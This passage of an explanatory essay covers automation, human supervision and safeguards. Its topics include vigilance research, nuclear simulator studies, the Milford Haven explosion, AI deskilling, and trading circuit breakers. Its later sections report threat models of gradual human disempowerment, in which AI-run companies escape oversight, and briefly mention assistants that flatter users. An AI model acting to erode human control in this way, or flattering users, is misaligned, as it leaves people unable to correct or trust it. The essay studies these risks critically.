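It is also unclear why watchers detect fewer signals over time. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research on this decline, gives two explanations, which may both apply: watchers become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or they demand more evidence before responding. *Beyond detection rate* points out that experiments that report only the share of signals detected can't distinguish between these explanations.

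Watchers who require stronger evidence before they respond will miss more jumps, even if they see as well as before. Suppose the evidence for a jump fluctuates, and is on average two standard deviations higher when a jump has occurred. A watcher who responds to anything more than one standard deviation above normal catches 84% of jumps and raises a false alarm 16% of the time. Raising the threshold to 1.4 reduces false alarms to 8% and detections to 73%. Operators have good reason to raise their threshold in a plant where nearly every odd reading turns out to be harmless, and Citigroup's traders may have done much the same with their pop-ups.

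Trust in a reliable machine also makes people check it less, which psychologists call complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures.

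Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Employers often automate a task so that its operator can do something else, which creates the conditions for complacency.

### Taking over after a failure

Someone who hasn't been paying attention has to catch up before acting. Researchers use the term *situation awareness* for a person's grasp of what a system is doing and what it will do next. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. They then made the program fail. People with lower awareness took longer to decide on their own after the failure. The amount of control they had kept while the program was working made a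 large difference, which suggests that people are less informed when they passively follow a decision than when they make it.

Endsley and Kaber followed this up in the laboratory with thirty people and several levels of automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Automating the execution of actions helped most while everything worked, but it slowed recovery after a failure. People's awareness was higher, however, when the choice between options was automated.

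In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the rule that more automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Three of them had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The experiments measured too many different things for their results to be averaged directly, so the meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and checked whether the results followed the same order. A score of +1 means the measure rises with every step up in automation, and −1 means it falls with every step.

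| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages fit the lumberjack effect, but they show only its direction. We can't tell from a score of −0.34 whether people took two seconds longer or two minutes. The most striking score was −0.90, for performance after a failure when automation had gone from analysing information to choosing the action. That score seems to rest on only two experiments, because the other four that tested this change didn't measure how people performed after a failure. Even so, it has become a popular argument for leaving the choice of action to people.

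### Nuclear operators in realistic simulators

Most of the people in those 18 experiments were students who had trained for a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the experiments used anyone else. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect of automation. The meta-analysis therefore provides very little evidence about professionals.

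In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed an experiment that other researchers had led in 2002. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room, helped by a computerised procedure system that had a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. The crews' awareness rose as automation increased, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it should fall. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

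Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, place this experiment alongside three others. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators unused to such a system helped when something failed. The researchers searched performance data, video and interviews for moments when operators had lost track. They narrowed these to 17 probable cases for experts to examine, but did not find the decline in performance they expected. In another 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or performance after a failure. That result is weaker evidence about real crews, because the participants worked alone and, according to one description in the slides, were mostly engineers.

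The remaining study, from 1998, casts doubt on the idea of a degree of automation. Experts had sorted six plant scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the sorting from records of how often and how long controllers, protections and automatic programs had been active, and how often operators had stepped in. They could get almost any ranking by changing the formula. A working plant has hundreds of loops, some in automatic and some in manual, so a single level describes it poorly. According to a US aviation report that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, several airlines reached a similar conclusion about cockpits. The airlines had begun with rigidly defined levels and later let pilots combine automatic features as the situation required.

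Wickens and colleagues agree that too few studies have used real operators, but they dispute that the experiment with licensed crews was a fair test. Their most serious objection is that a valve in the simulated plant failed to close while the procedure system kept working. Crews with more help might well diagnose a stuck valve faster, but testing the lumberjack effect requires seeing how they cope when the help itself disappears or gives wrong advice. Both situations matter to a plant manager, since equipment often breaks while the controls are fine.

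They also object that awareness was measured by asking operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare gains with losses. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since they reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

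The experiment was also small, with eight crews in each condition. If automation worsened performance by half a standard deviation, a simple comparison of eight crews with and without it would detect the difference less than a quarter of the time. The evidence that awareness rose is also weak, because the overall statistical test was right at the conventional limit (p = 0.05). Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that nobody should apply the student results to a control room without further evidence, but not that control rooms are free of the problem.

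### Why the findings may differ

Much of the conflict disappears if the effect depends on practice. Licensed nuclear operators regularly rehearse failures in simulators as part of their job, which is close to what Bainbridge recommended for people who no longer control a process by hand. If such crews cope well, that is consistent with both the argument and its critics' view. The students had no professional skill to use or lose.

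An experiment that lasts an afternoon can measure attention and awareness, but not the loss of skill over months or years. Neither the laboratory experiments nor the simulator studies followed people for long enough to measure that loss, so this part of Bainbridge's argument has had the weakest test.

What the automation displays probably also matters. A system that takes a crew through a written procedure shows each step, so the crew can follow along even if they no longer carry out the steps. A controller that silently moves a valve gives them much less to follow. Crew members can also correct one another, whereas most laboratory subjects worked alone. Research on cars is similarly divided. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies find drivers looking away from the road much more often when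 the system is on, while others contradict this finding.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to both camps' assumption that people are components whose performance engineers should measure and make more uniform. Designers work from an imagined version of a job that always differs from the real one, and people improvise to make up the difference. Hollnagel and Dekker cite a study of a new patient monitor for heart operations. Before each operation, staff went through an elaborate routine of labelling channels and rearranging windows so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time.

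If Hollnagel and Dekker are right, a company that automates a job also loses the unrecorded adjustments people made while doing it, and may find out only when the system meets a situation its designers hadn't imagined. They argue that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else only if the parts of the system don't interact. In a coupled plant or market, the parts always interact. The paper has no new measurements, so it can't settle whether more automation makes takeovers worse, but it explains why a supervisor's value is easy to underestimate, since successful improvisations rarely leave a record. Improvisation can also do harm, as it did when Knight's technicians removed the working code from seven servers.

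### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

A supervisor can be skilled, awake and in charge, and still be unable to find out what is wrong. On a Sunday morning in July 1994, lightning disturbed several units at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The operators got the plant running again, but a valve that should have let liquid out of one column stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the column and escaped through the relief system towards the flare, which burns off surplus gas. The flare's collecting drum overfilled, a corroded pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked out and exploded at 1:23 p.m. Nobody died, but the blast and fires did extensive damage.

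By then, staff had faced "a barrage of alarms for five hours", according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's workplace safety regulator. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or 25 a minute. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm*, a trade-press article, puts the most an operator can sustain at about two a minute, with four or five possible for short periods.

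Even with fewer alarms, the operators might have missed the fault. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the displays gave no proper overview of the process. Suppose 100 tonnes an hour flow into a column and 20 flow out. The column must be gaining 80 tonnes an hour, whatever the valve indicator shows. An operator can work that out in a few seconds if both figures are on one screen, but may never think to do so if they are on separate pages and a new alarm sounds every few seconds.

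The alarm system, itself automated, failed in a familiar way. Engineers can set a sensible limit for each measurement, but one disturbance in a coupled plant pushes many measurements past their limits at once. The operators were formally on the loop, with the authority to shut the unit down, but as the alarms piled up they were in practice closer to being out of the loop.

HSE also lists poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. Knight's staff similarly tried to repair a router without disconnecting it, but they had 45 minutes, while the refinery's staff had nearly five hours. The staff at Milford Haven were present and had time to act, but they lacked a reliable picture of the plant. The case is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that accidents happen because firms remove people,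 or that they happen because machines are too fast for people.

### When the automation is an AI model

Good evidence of skill loss among experienced professionals has come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to point out possible polyps during bowel examinations. Doctors still did some examinations without the system, so the study could compare their unaided performance before and after it was introduced. In the three months before, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

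The doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months. But the study was not randomized, so differences between the two groups of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. The result also concerns only examinations without AI. A clinic whose system never fails might still find more adenomas overall, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on learning new skills, in which 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a person needs to supervise an AI's code. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to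 explain things tended to learn more than those who handed over the work. The experiment covered a single session, so it can't show whether the gap lasts.

Bainbridge had already noted that checking a machine's advice can take more work than the advice saves. She cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Language models may increase this burden, since their answers are often long and plausible even when wrong.

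Doctors and programmers are imperfect proxies for plant operators and traders. A plant or a market responds to every correction, unlike a polyp under examination, so a person out of practice can make it less stable. The supply of practised people could also shrink quickly. At ENEOS, a learned controller took over the butadiene column in 2022, and anyone who has joined the crew since then may never have run the column by hand for a whole shift.

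## Why firms remove people, and how far the practice could spread

The learned controller at ENEOS saved steam and operators' time immediately, while any loss of skill among the crew would show up years later. Firms face a similar imbalance when they decide whether a person must approve an automated action. The firm itself loses money while it waits for approval, through missed trades or idle equipment, but if its automation later helps to destabilise a market or a grid, much of the harm falls on other people.

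### A choice between two firms

Suppose two trading firms compete for $10 million of profit a year. Each can have a person approve every order or let its program trade alone. If they make the same choice, they split the profit equally. If only one removes approval, that firm trades faster and takes $8 million. Suppose also that each program trading without approval causes an average of $6 million of damage a year through instability: $1 million to its owner, $1 million to the rival and $4 million to everyone else.

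| | Firm A | Firm B | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep approval | $5m | $5m | 0 |
| Only A removes it | $7m | $1m | −$4m |
| Only B removes it | $1m | $7m | −$4m |
| Both remove it | $3m | $3m | −$8m |

Firms A and B face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $2 million more by removing approval, whatever the other does, so both remove it and earn $3 million each instead of the $5 million each would earn if both kept it. Neither gains by restoring approval alone, because its earnings would fall to $1 million.

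The table is based on the assumption that approval prevents the damage, which is often doubtful. A person who approves every correction adds delay to the loop. Citigroup's trader approved the mistaken order twice. If approval doesn't make a loop safer, removing it doesn't harm anyone else.

A firm has less incentive to remove approval when it bears more of the damage it causes. Removing approval wins $3 million from the rival in every case, so it is profitable only while the firm's own share of the damage is below $3 million. If each firm had to pay for all $6 million of the damage it caused, both would keep approval. They would also keep it if customers paid a supervised firm over $2 million a year extra for reliability.

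Plant owners bear more of the harm from their own failures than traders do, because a runaway reactor destroys their own product and possibly their own plant. This may be why ENEOS and Google introduced their learned controllers so cautiously. Virginia's data centres, by contrast, protect themselves by disconnecting, which leaves the grid operator to deal with the surplus power.

Having to bear a loss won't make a firm guard against it if the firm doesn't foresee it. Knight bore its own losses in 2012, but the prospect of losing money had not led it to enforce its position limit. A firm also can't lose more than it owns, so others bear any damage beyond that, whatever the rules are.

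### What a few millionths of a second are worth

The best measurements of competitive pressure come from the races between programs to trade against outdated orders, which Aquilina and colleagues timed in millionths of a second. Their other results for the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015 include:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 share | 537 |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
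| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Races in which the winner was losing money one second later | About 20% |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Total value of races in share markets worldwide | About $5 billion a year |

The worldwide figure is an extrapolation from London. Race profits came to about £53 for every £1 million traded outside races, while investors paid just over £300 in spreads on the same amount. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 17%, the amount by which the study expects ending the races to reduce the cost of liquidity.

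Slower traders bear much of this cost. In races, the top six firms did about 80% of the trading against waiting orders but owned only 42% of those orders. Everyone else owned the remaining 58%. A firm that needed a person's approval to cancel an outdated order would lose practically every race over it, and would have to widen its spread to cover the losses.

However fast trading becomes, firms still compete to be faster. A 2015 theoretical paper by Budish, Cramton and Shim, on which the London study builds, showed that even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and had identical equipment, one would still win, because exchanges process orders one at a time. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm pays for speed to avoid losses and investors ultimately pay through the spread.

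These measurements show that delay is expensive, but they don't measure instability. The racing firms had already taken people out of individual trades, so the study can't show what changes when a firm does that. Comparable data are also rare. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examined public data from CME, the Chicago futures exchange, for orders that arrive within millionths of a second of each other. Its leading explanation for the close timing is that firms were racing, but the public feed leaves out the failed attempts that would confirm this.

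### When customers' agents and sellers' agents respond to one another

Similar loops could form wherever programs both set prices and choose suppliers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Australian government commissioned, gives the hypothetical example of an insurance or energy market in which AI agents shop on behalf of customers. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. That supplier raises its price in response to the surge, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too.

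Whether this settles down depends on how many customers react. Suppose 10,000 households buy electricity from two suppliers. Each supplier adds $1 to its monthly bill for every 100 customers above 5,000, because it has to buy extra power at short notice, and takes off $1 for every 100 below. Supplier A starts with 5,500 customers, so its bill is $10 higher than B's. The table shows how many customers A has after each round of switching.

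| Customers who switch per $1 of difference | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,500 | 5,450 | 5,405 | 5,365 | 5,328 |
| 120 | 5,500 | 4,300 | 5,980 | 3,628 | 6,921 |

The arithmetic is the same as for the reactor controller, whose error grew once its gain was above 2. Each customer who switches per dollar adds 0.02 to the gain, so the swings grow when more than 100 switch per dollar. This happens even though every household's agent works correctly, picking the cheaper supplier at the prices it receives. A supplier whose manager had to approve each price change might take on over a thousand customers at a loss while waiting for approval, so it would have a reason to automate its prices as well. Fixed-term contracts and notice periods would slow the cycle, as they do when people switch by hand.

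Nobody has yet reported such a cycle among AI agents. The closest evidence from a real market concerns simpler programs. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% after algorithmic pricing arrived in local markets with two or three competitors. The programs evidently responded to one another, but prices stayed high instead of swinging. This result fits the payoff table in one respect, since sellers gained at drivers' expense.

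In simulations by Piatti and others, language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery and quickly used it up in most rounds, although they could have sustained it. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint doesn't solve this, because an organisation that tells its agents to hold back loses out to those that don't. They recommend human approval for expensive or irreversible purchases, but acknowledge that this slows a system down and makes it harder to expand. If both sides fully automate a deal, it may close before anyone can step in.

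Some of the necessary infrastructure is already in use. Since January 2026, customers of two Australian banks have been able to authorise an AI agent to buy things for them through Mastercard's Agent Pay. Reid and colleagues describe such deployments as still small.

### Companies that trade mainly with one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch imagined where the same pressure might lead a whole economy. In this story, software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, forming what Critch calls a production web, and replace their remaining staff.

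Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the records they relied on. Boards can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

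Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, banks automate themselves. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Competition works like a control loop that corrects departures from faster production by any company. Fixing or closing one company would therefore achieve little, so Critch suggests reducing the competitive pressure itself.

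How far the practice spreads depends largely on how much human approval holds a company back. A company that grows by 10% a year becomes 6.7 times as large in 20 years. If human approval cut its growth to 9%, it would end up 17% smaller than an unsupervised rival, and could probably survive. If approval cut growth to 5%, it would end up 61% smaller. In a trading race, a firm that waits for approval always loses. On a distillation column that needs adjusting every 15 minutes, waiting may make almost no difference. Critch notes that competitive pressure probably differs between industries and that companies have sometimes raced to raise standards. The story doesn't estimate how much approval would slow growth in any industry, so it describes a possible path without showing how likely it is.

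### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more systematically that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to be at a disadvantage against those that don't. Their argument has six steps, some with much more evidence behind them than others.

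| Step, in paraphrase | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees it. | A judgement about history |
| 2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. | Voting and buying are observable; nobody has seen a modern economy that doesn't need people |
| 3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. | Replacement has begun in some jobs; the loss of influence is a forecast |
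| 4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively. | Some, such as the German petrol prices |
| 5. Lost influence in one area weakens it in others, as when wealth buys political power. | Familiar among people; a forecast for AI |
| 6. People could permanently lose the ability to command resources or shape events. | Scenario only |

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks though they may still grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet their basic needs. The payoff table and the trading races support part of the third step by showing why firms would stop waiting for people, but they don't show that people would lose the power to choose what firms are for.

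### Owners, governments and customers

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, Tom Davidson argues that people may stop earning wages but will still own the companies. An owner can let AI systems run a business with no oversight and still receive the profit, so competition gives owners no reason to give up ownership. Even if AI systems earned income, governments could tax it. If AI systems earned 80% of all income and people 20%, a 50% tax on AI income would bring people's share to 60%.

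Defenders of the scenario reply that ownership on paper can come to matter less. English landowners kept their estates through the Industrial Revolution but had little part in the new wealth, and kings kept their thrones after losing most of their power. A board might question its automated chief executive every week at first, then every month, then hardly ever, because rival boards are doing the same. Each board might prefer that all of them kept the meetings, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. This reply plausibly explains why supervision would decline, but not why owners would fail to act once they stopped receiving money.

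Ownership is also very unequal. Davidson accepts that power will probably become highly concentrated in a few people, and guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either that concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people intend. This is a personal estimate, but the reasoning behind it is stronger than the case for total disempowerment. Someone who lives on wages and owns no shares might not notice much difference between a few people holding power and everyone losing it.

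The same inequality limits how well consumer demand can protect people. If people hold most of the money, companies must sell what people want, even if AI systems produce all of it, but this protects only those with money to spend. Customer satisfaction also doesn't prove that people are in control, since people in Critch's story enjoy cheap goods for years while their influence shrinks.

Governments could restrict companies that become dangerous, and Davidson expects agreement to be feasible because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. In Critch's third version, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries follow or fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state would reliably keep the economy in check, because companies can buy political influence and a state funded by taxes on AI companies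 depends less on its citizens. The argument against relying on governments is strongest for rules that put a country at a disadvantage if it acts alone, and weaker for rules that prevent losses at home, such as limits on faulty trading programs.

AI could also strengthen oversight. Davidson expects leaders to have truthful AI advisers that would warn them if they were losing control, and Kulveit and colleagues consider AI delegates that represent people's interests at machine speed. Both ideas require AI that people can trust, and Davidson finds the disempowerment argument much more convincing if AI can't be trusted. People would also have to want the truth, and in Davidson's attempt at the strongest version of that argument, customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks.

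Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence leads to another. Real societies also produce negative feedback, as people who dislike a change organise against it. Jedlička still warns that the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

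Negative feedback is also delayed in politics. Enforceable US standards for data centres passed their final industry ballot 27 months after the 2024 disconnection in Virginia, and by then a much larger disconnection had happened there.

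## Automatic halts, limits and kill switches

Politics corrects such problems over months or years, but markets also have safeguards that act in seconds or less, many of which regulators introduced or tightened after the crashes of 1987 and 2010. In the United States, an order meets them roughly in this sequence:

| Safeguard | Measures | Trigger | Effect | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
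| Firm's own checks | Price and size of each order; total exposure | A preset limit | Blocks the order | Staff correct the order or approve a higher limit |
| Price band | A share's price against its recent average | A price too far from the average | Prevents trades at that price | Trading continues inside the band |
| Pause in one share | Time the price spends stuck at the band | 15 seconds | Stops trading in that share for five minutes | Auction on the share's main exchange |
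| Market-wide circuit breaker | S&P 500 against the previous day's close | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | Stops all share trading for 15 minutes or the rest of the day | Auctions, share by share |
| Kill switch | Whatever its owner monitors | Usually a person's decision | Cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones | Staff switch trading back on |

The first four normally work without anyone's approval, although people chose the thresholds.

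### The firm's own checks

US brokers must follow the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which Knight Capital broke in 2012. According to SEC staff guidance, a broker must block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset total of credit or capital, and reject any single order whose price or size is outside set bounds. The legal publisher JD Supra reports that these checks must be automatic and happen before the trade.

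Brokers have often applied the rule badly. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US broker regulator FINRA, lists firms that exempted some order types from their price checks, set limits too high for their business, or let staff raise limits during the day without approval. Others relied on separate systems and never checked the total across them.

A series of small orders can also get past checks that would stop a large one. If each order may be priced up to 1% above the latest price, ten orders in a row can push the price up by over 10% without breaking the limit. FINRA therefore recommends comparing later orders with the price at the time of the first one.

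The EU's Regulation 2017/589 requires algorithmic trading firms to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. They must also disable a strategy after a set number of repetitions, until a designated employee switches it on again. Firms that give clients direct access to an exchange must hold them to preset trading and credit limits, as Markets Media notes.

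#### A faulty program with and without a limit

Suppose a faulty program buys 100 shares fifty times a second at $40 a share. Each order is worth only $4,000 and passes any ordinary size check, but together they add $200,000 a second to the firm's position. Suppose also that every $10 million of buying raises the price by 1%. After the buying stops, the price returns to its starting point, and the firm's sales then push it down as far as its purchases pushed it up. On average, the firm overpays by half the price rise when it buys and loses the same amount again when it sells.

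| What stops the program | Time | Position | Price rise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit of $2 million | 10 seconds | $2 million | 0.2% | $4,000 |
| The same limit, with position data 5 seconds old | 15 seconds | $3 million | 0.3% | $9,000 |
| A person | 1 minute | $12 million | 1.2% | $144,000 |
| A person | 5 minutes | $60 million | 6% | $3.6 million |
| A person | 10 minutes | $120 million | 12% | $14.4 million |

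The five-minute stop leaves a position 30 times as large as the automatic limit does, but the loss is 900 times as large because the price rise also grows with time. In many real markets, the price rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the amount bought. The loss would then be about 160 times as large.

A $2 million limit would also block a legitimate $3 million purchase, so firms have a reason to set limits higher than safety alone would suggest. A position limit can miss some faults. If the program repeatedly buys and then sells the same 100 shares, its position never exceeds $4,000, but with a one-cent spread it loses $25 a second, or $7,500 in five minutes. The EU's limit on repetitions could catch this fault.

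### Price bands and pauses in single shares

Once an order reaches a US exchange, rules called limit up-limit down (LULD) allow it to trade only within a set percentage of the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the limit is 5% for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others. In an example from the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), a large company's share with an average price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. The 5% limit rises to 10% in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

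If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues as normal if buyers take those offers or the sellers cancel them in time. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then holds an auction to set a new price. Other exchanges wait for the main exchange to reopen trading.

In 2025, 10,763 of the 97,195 countdowns led to a pause, or about one in nine. Pauses rose by 22% from 2024, and about 65% of them were in shares of smaller companies priced at $3 or more. The committee saw no need to change the bands.

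Because the band follows the price, it stops sudden moves but not slow ones. A share that loses half a percent a minute will be down 26% after an hour without touching a 5% band. For a program that sells steadily, as Citigroup's did in 2022, the firm's own limits matter more than the band.

Overnight trading will have looser protection. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., expected to take effect on 6 December 2026. For most shares, the lower limit will be 20% below the lower of the day's closing price and the last sale before 7:45 p.m., and the upper limit will be 20% above the higher of the two. If a share closes at $50 and last trades at $52, its overnight range is $40 to $62.40.

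Overnight prices that reach the band won't trigger an automatic pause. Staff at the share's main exchange can halt trading if they think it necessary, but the share then can't reopen until the overnight session ends. The exchanges plan to collect data and propose permanent rules later. Until then, a person must judge whether a price at the band reflects news or an error, when the fewest traders are around to correct a wrong price.

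#### August 2015

Trading pauses in individual shares can interfere with one another. On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 opened sharply lower and fell a little more than 5%. The fall was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, but trading paused 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds that day. Some funds briefly traded more than 30% below their previous close, although the shares they held had fallen far less.

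Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. When trading in many of those shares was paused or had not yet opened, market makers could neither calculate the fund's value reliably nor hedge a purchase. The pauses therefore removed the buyers who would have corrected the price. Similarly, each protection trip in Spain's blackout made conditions worse for the plants still connected.

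#### Changes in Europe

The EU has left exchanges to choose their own thresholds. CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*, a law firm's briefing, describes draft standards that would require every trading venue to have trading halts, price limits or a similar mechanism. Venues would have to follow common principles when setting thresholds and publish information about them. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, sent the draft to the European Commission in April 2025. The Commission then had three months to decide whether to endorse it, according to Markets Media. The related changes to the EU's main trading directive apply only once each country has written them into national law. Countries had until 29 September 2025 to do this, but CMS's *Second ESMA Public Statement* notes that not all countries meet such deadlines.

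### Market-wide circuit breakers

Every second during the US trading day, a data system compares the S&P 500 with its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes. Each threshold can trigger only one halt a day, and neither can trigger one after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The US thresholds have often been out of date. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), the first version, from 1988, stopped trading when the Dow fell 250 points, which was then about 12%. By 1996 share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. Exchanges raised the thresholds, but the first halts, in October 1997, came at falls of about 4.5% and 7%, which the industry considered too small to justify a halt. The SEC then approved thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. In May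 2010 the market fell 9%, not far enough to trigger them, and the five-second pause in futures stopped the fall instead. The current percentages date from 2012.

South Korea's circuit breaker thresholds are 8%, 15% and 20%. The first two halts each last 20 minutes and end with a ten-minute auction, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the Korean exchange triggered its tenth circuit breaker of the year on 6 November 2026.

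#### March 2020

The current US circuit breakers first came into use when the Covid-19 pandemic hit share prices:

| Date in March 2020 | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts mostly worked as planned. Trading in all of the more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped promptly, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. But the futures exchange in Chicago did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and halted trading manually about a minute later. Traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during these delays across the four days, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Since October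 2020, futures have reopened five minutes before shares to give share traders a price to go by.

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market, because prices were less volatile after trading resumed. Its members came from exchanges and large trading firms, which had an interest in showing that their safeguards worked. The SEC found no sign of harm to the market but called the evidence that the halts had calmed it inconclusive. Prices usually move most just after the market opens and then settle, so they might have settled without the halts. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left almost no earlier trading to compare. Some shares also became more volatile after a halt.

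This reading is more convincing. On all four days, the index fell further after the halt and closed with a large loss. Investors had good reason to lower their estimates of what companies were worth, so the further falls don't show that the halts failed. For the same reason, the episode provides little evidence of how halts would work against a fall that trading programs had caused.

#### Rushing to sell before a halt

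A circuit breaker can also speed up a fall if investors sell early because they fear they won't be able to sell later. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. The best-known example is China's circuit breaker of January 2016, which stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of the new rules, and again on 7 January, when it fell from the first threshold to the second within a minute or two of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

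The narrow gap between the thresholds probably made the rush worse. An investor who needed cash that day had to sell before the index fell another two points, and knew that everyone else faced the same deadline. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes. But China's shares were already falling for other reasons, so nobody can tell how far they would have fallen without the rule.

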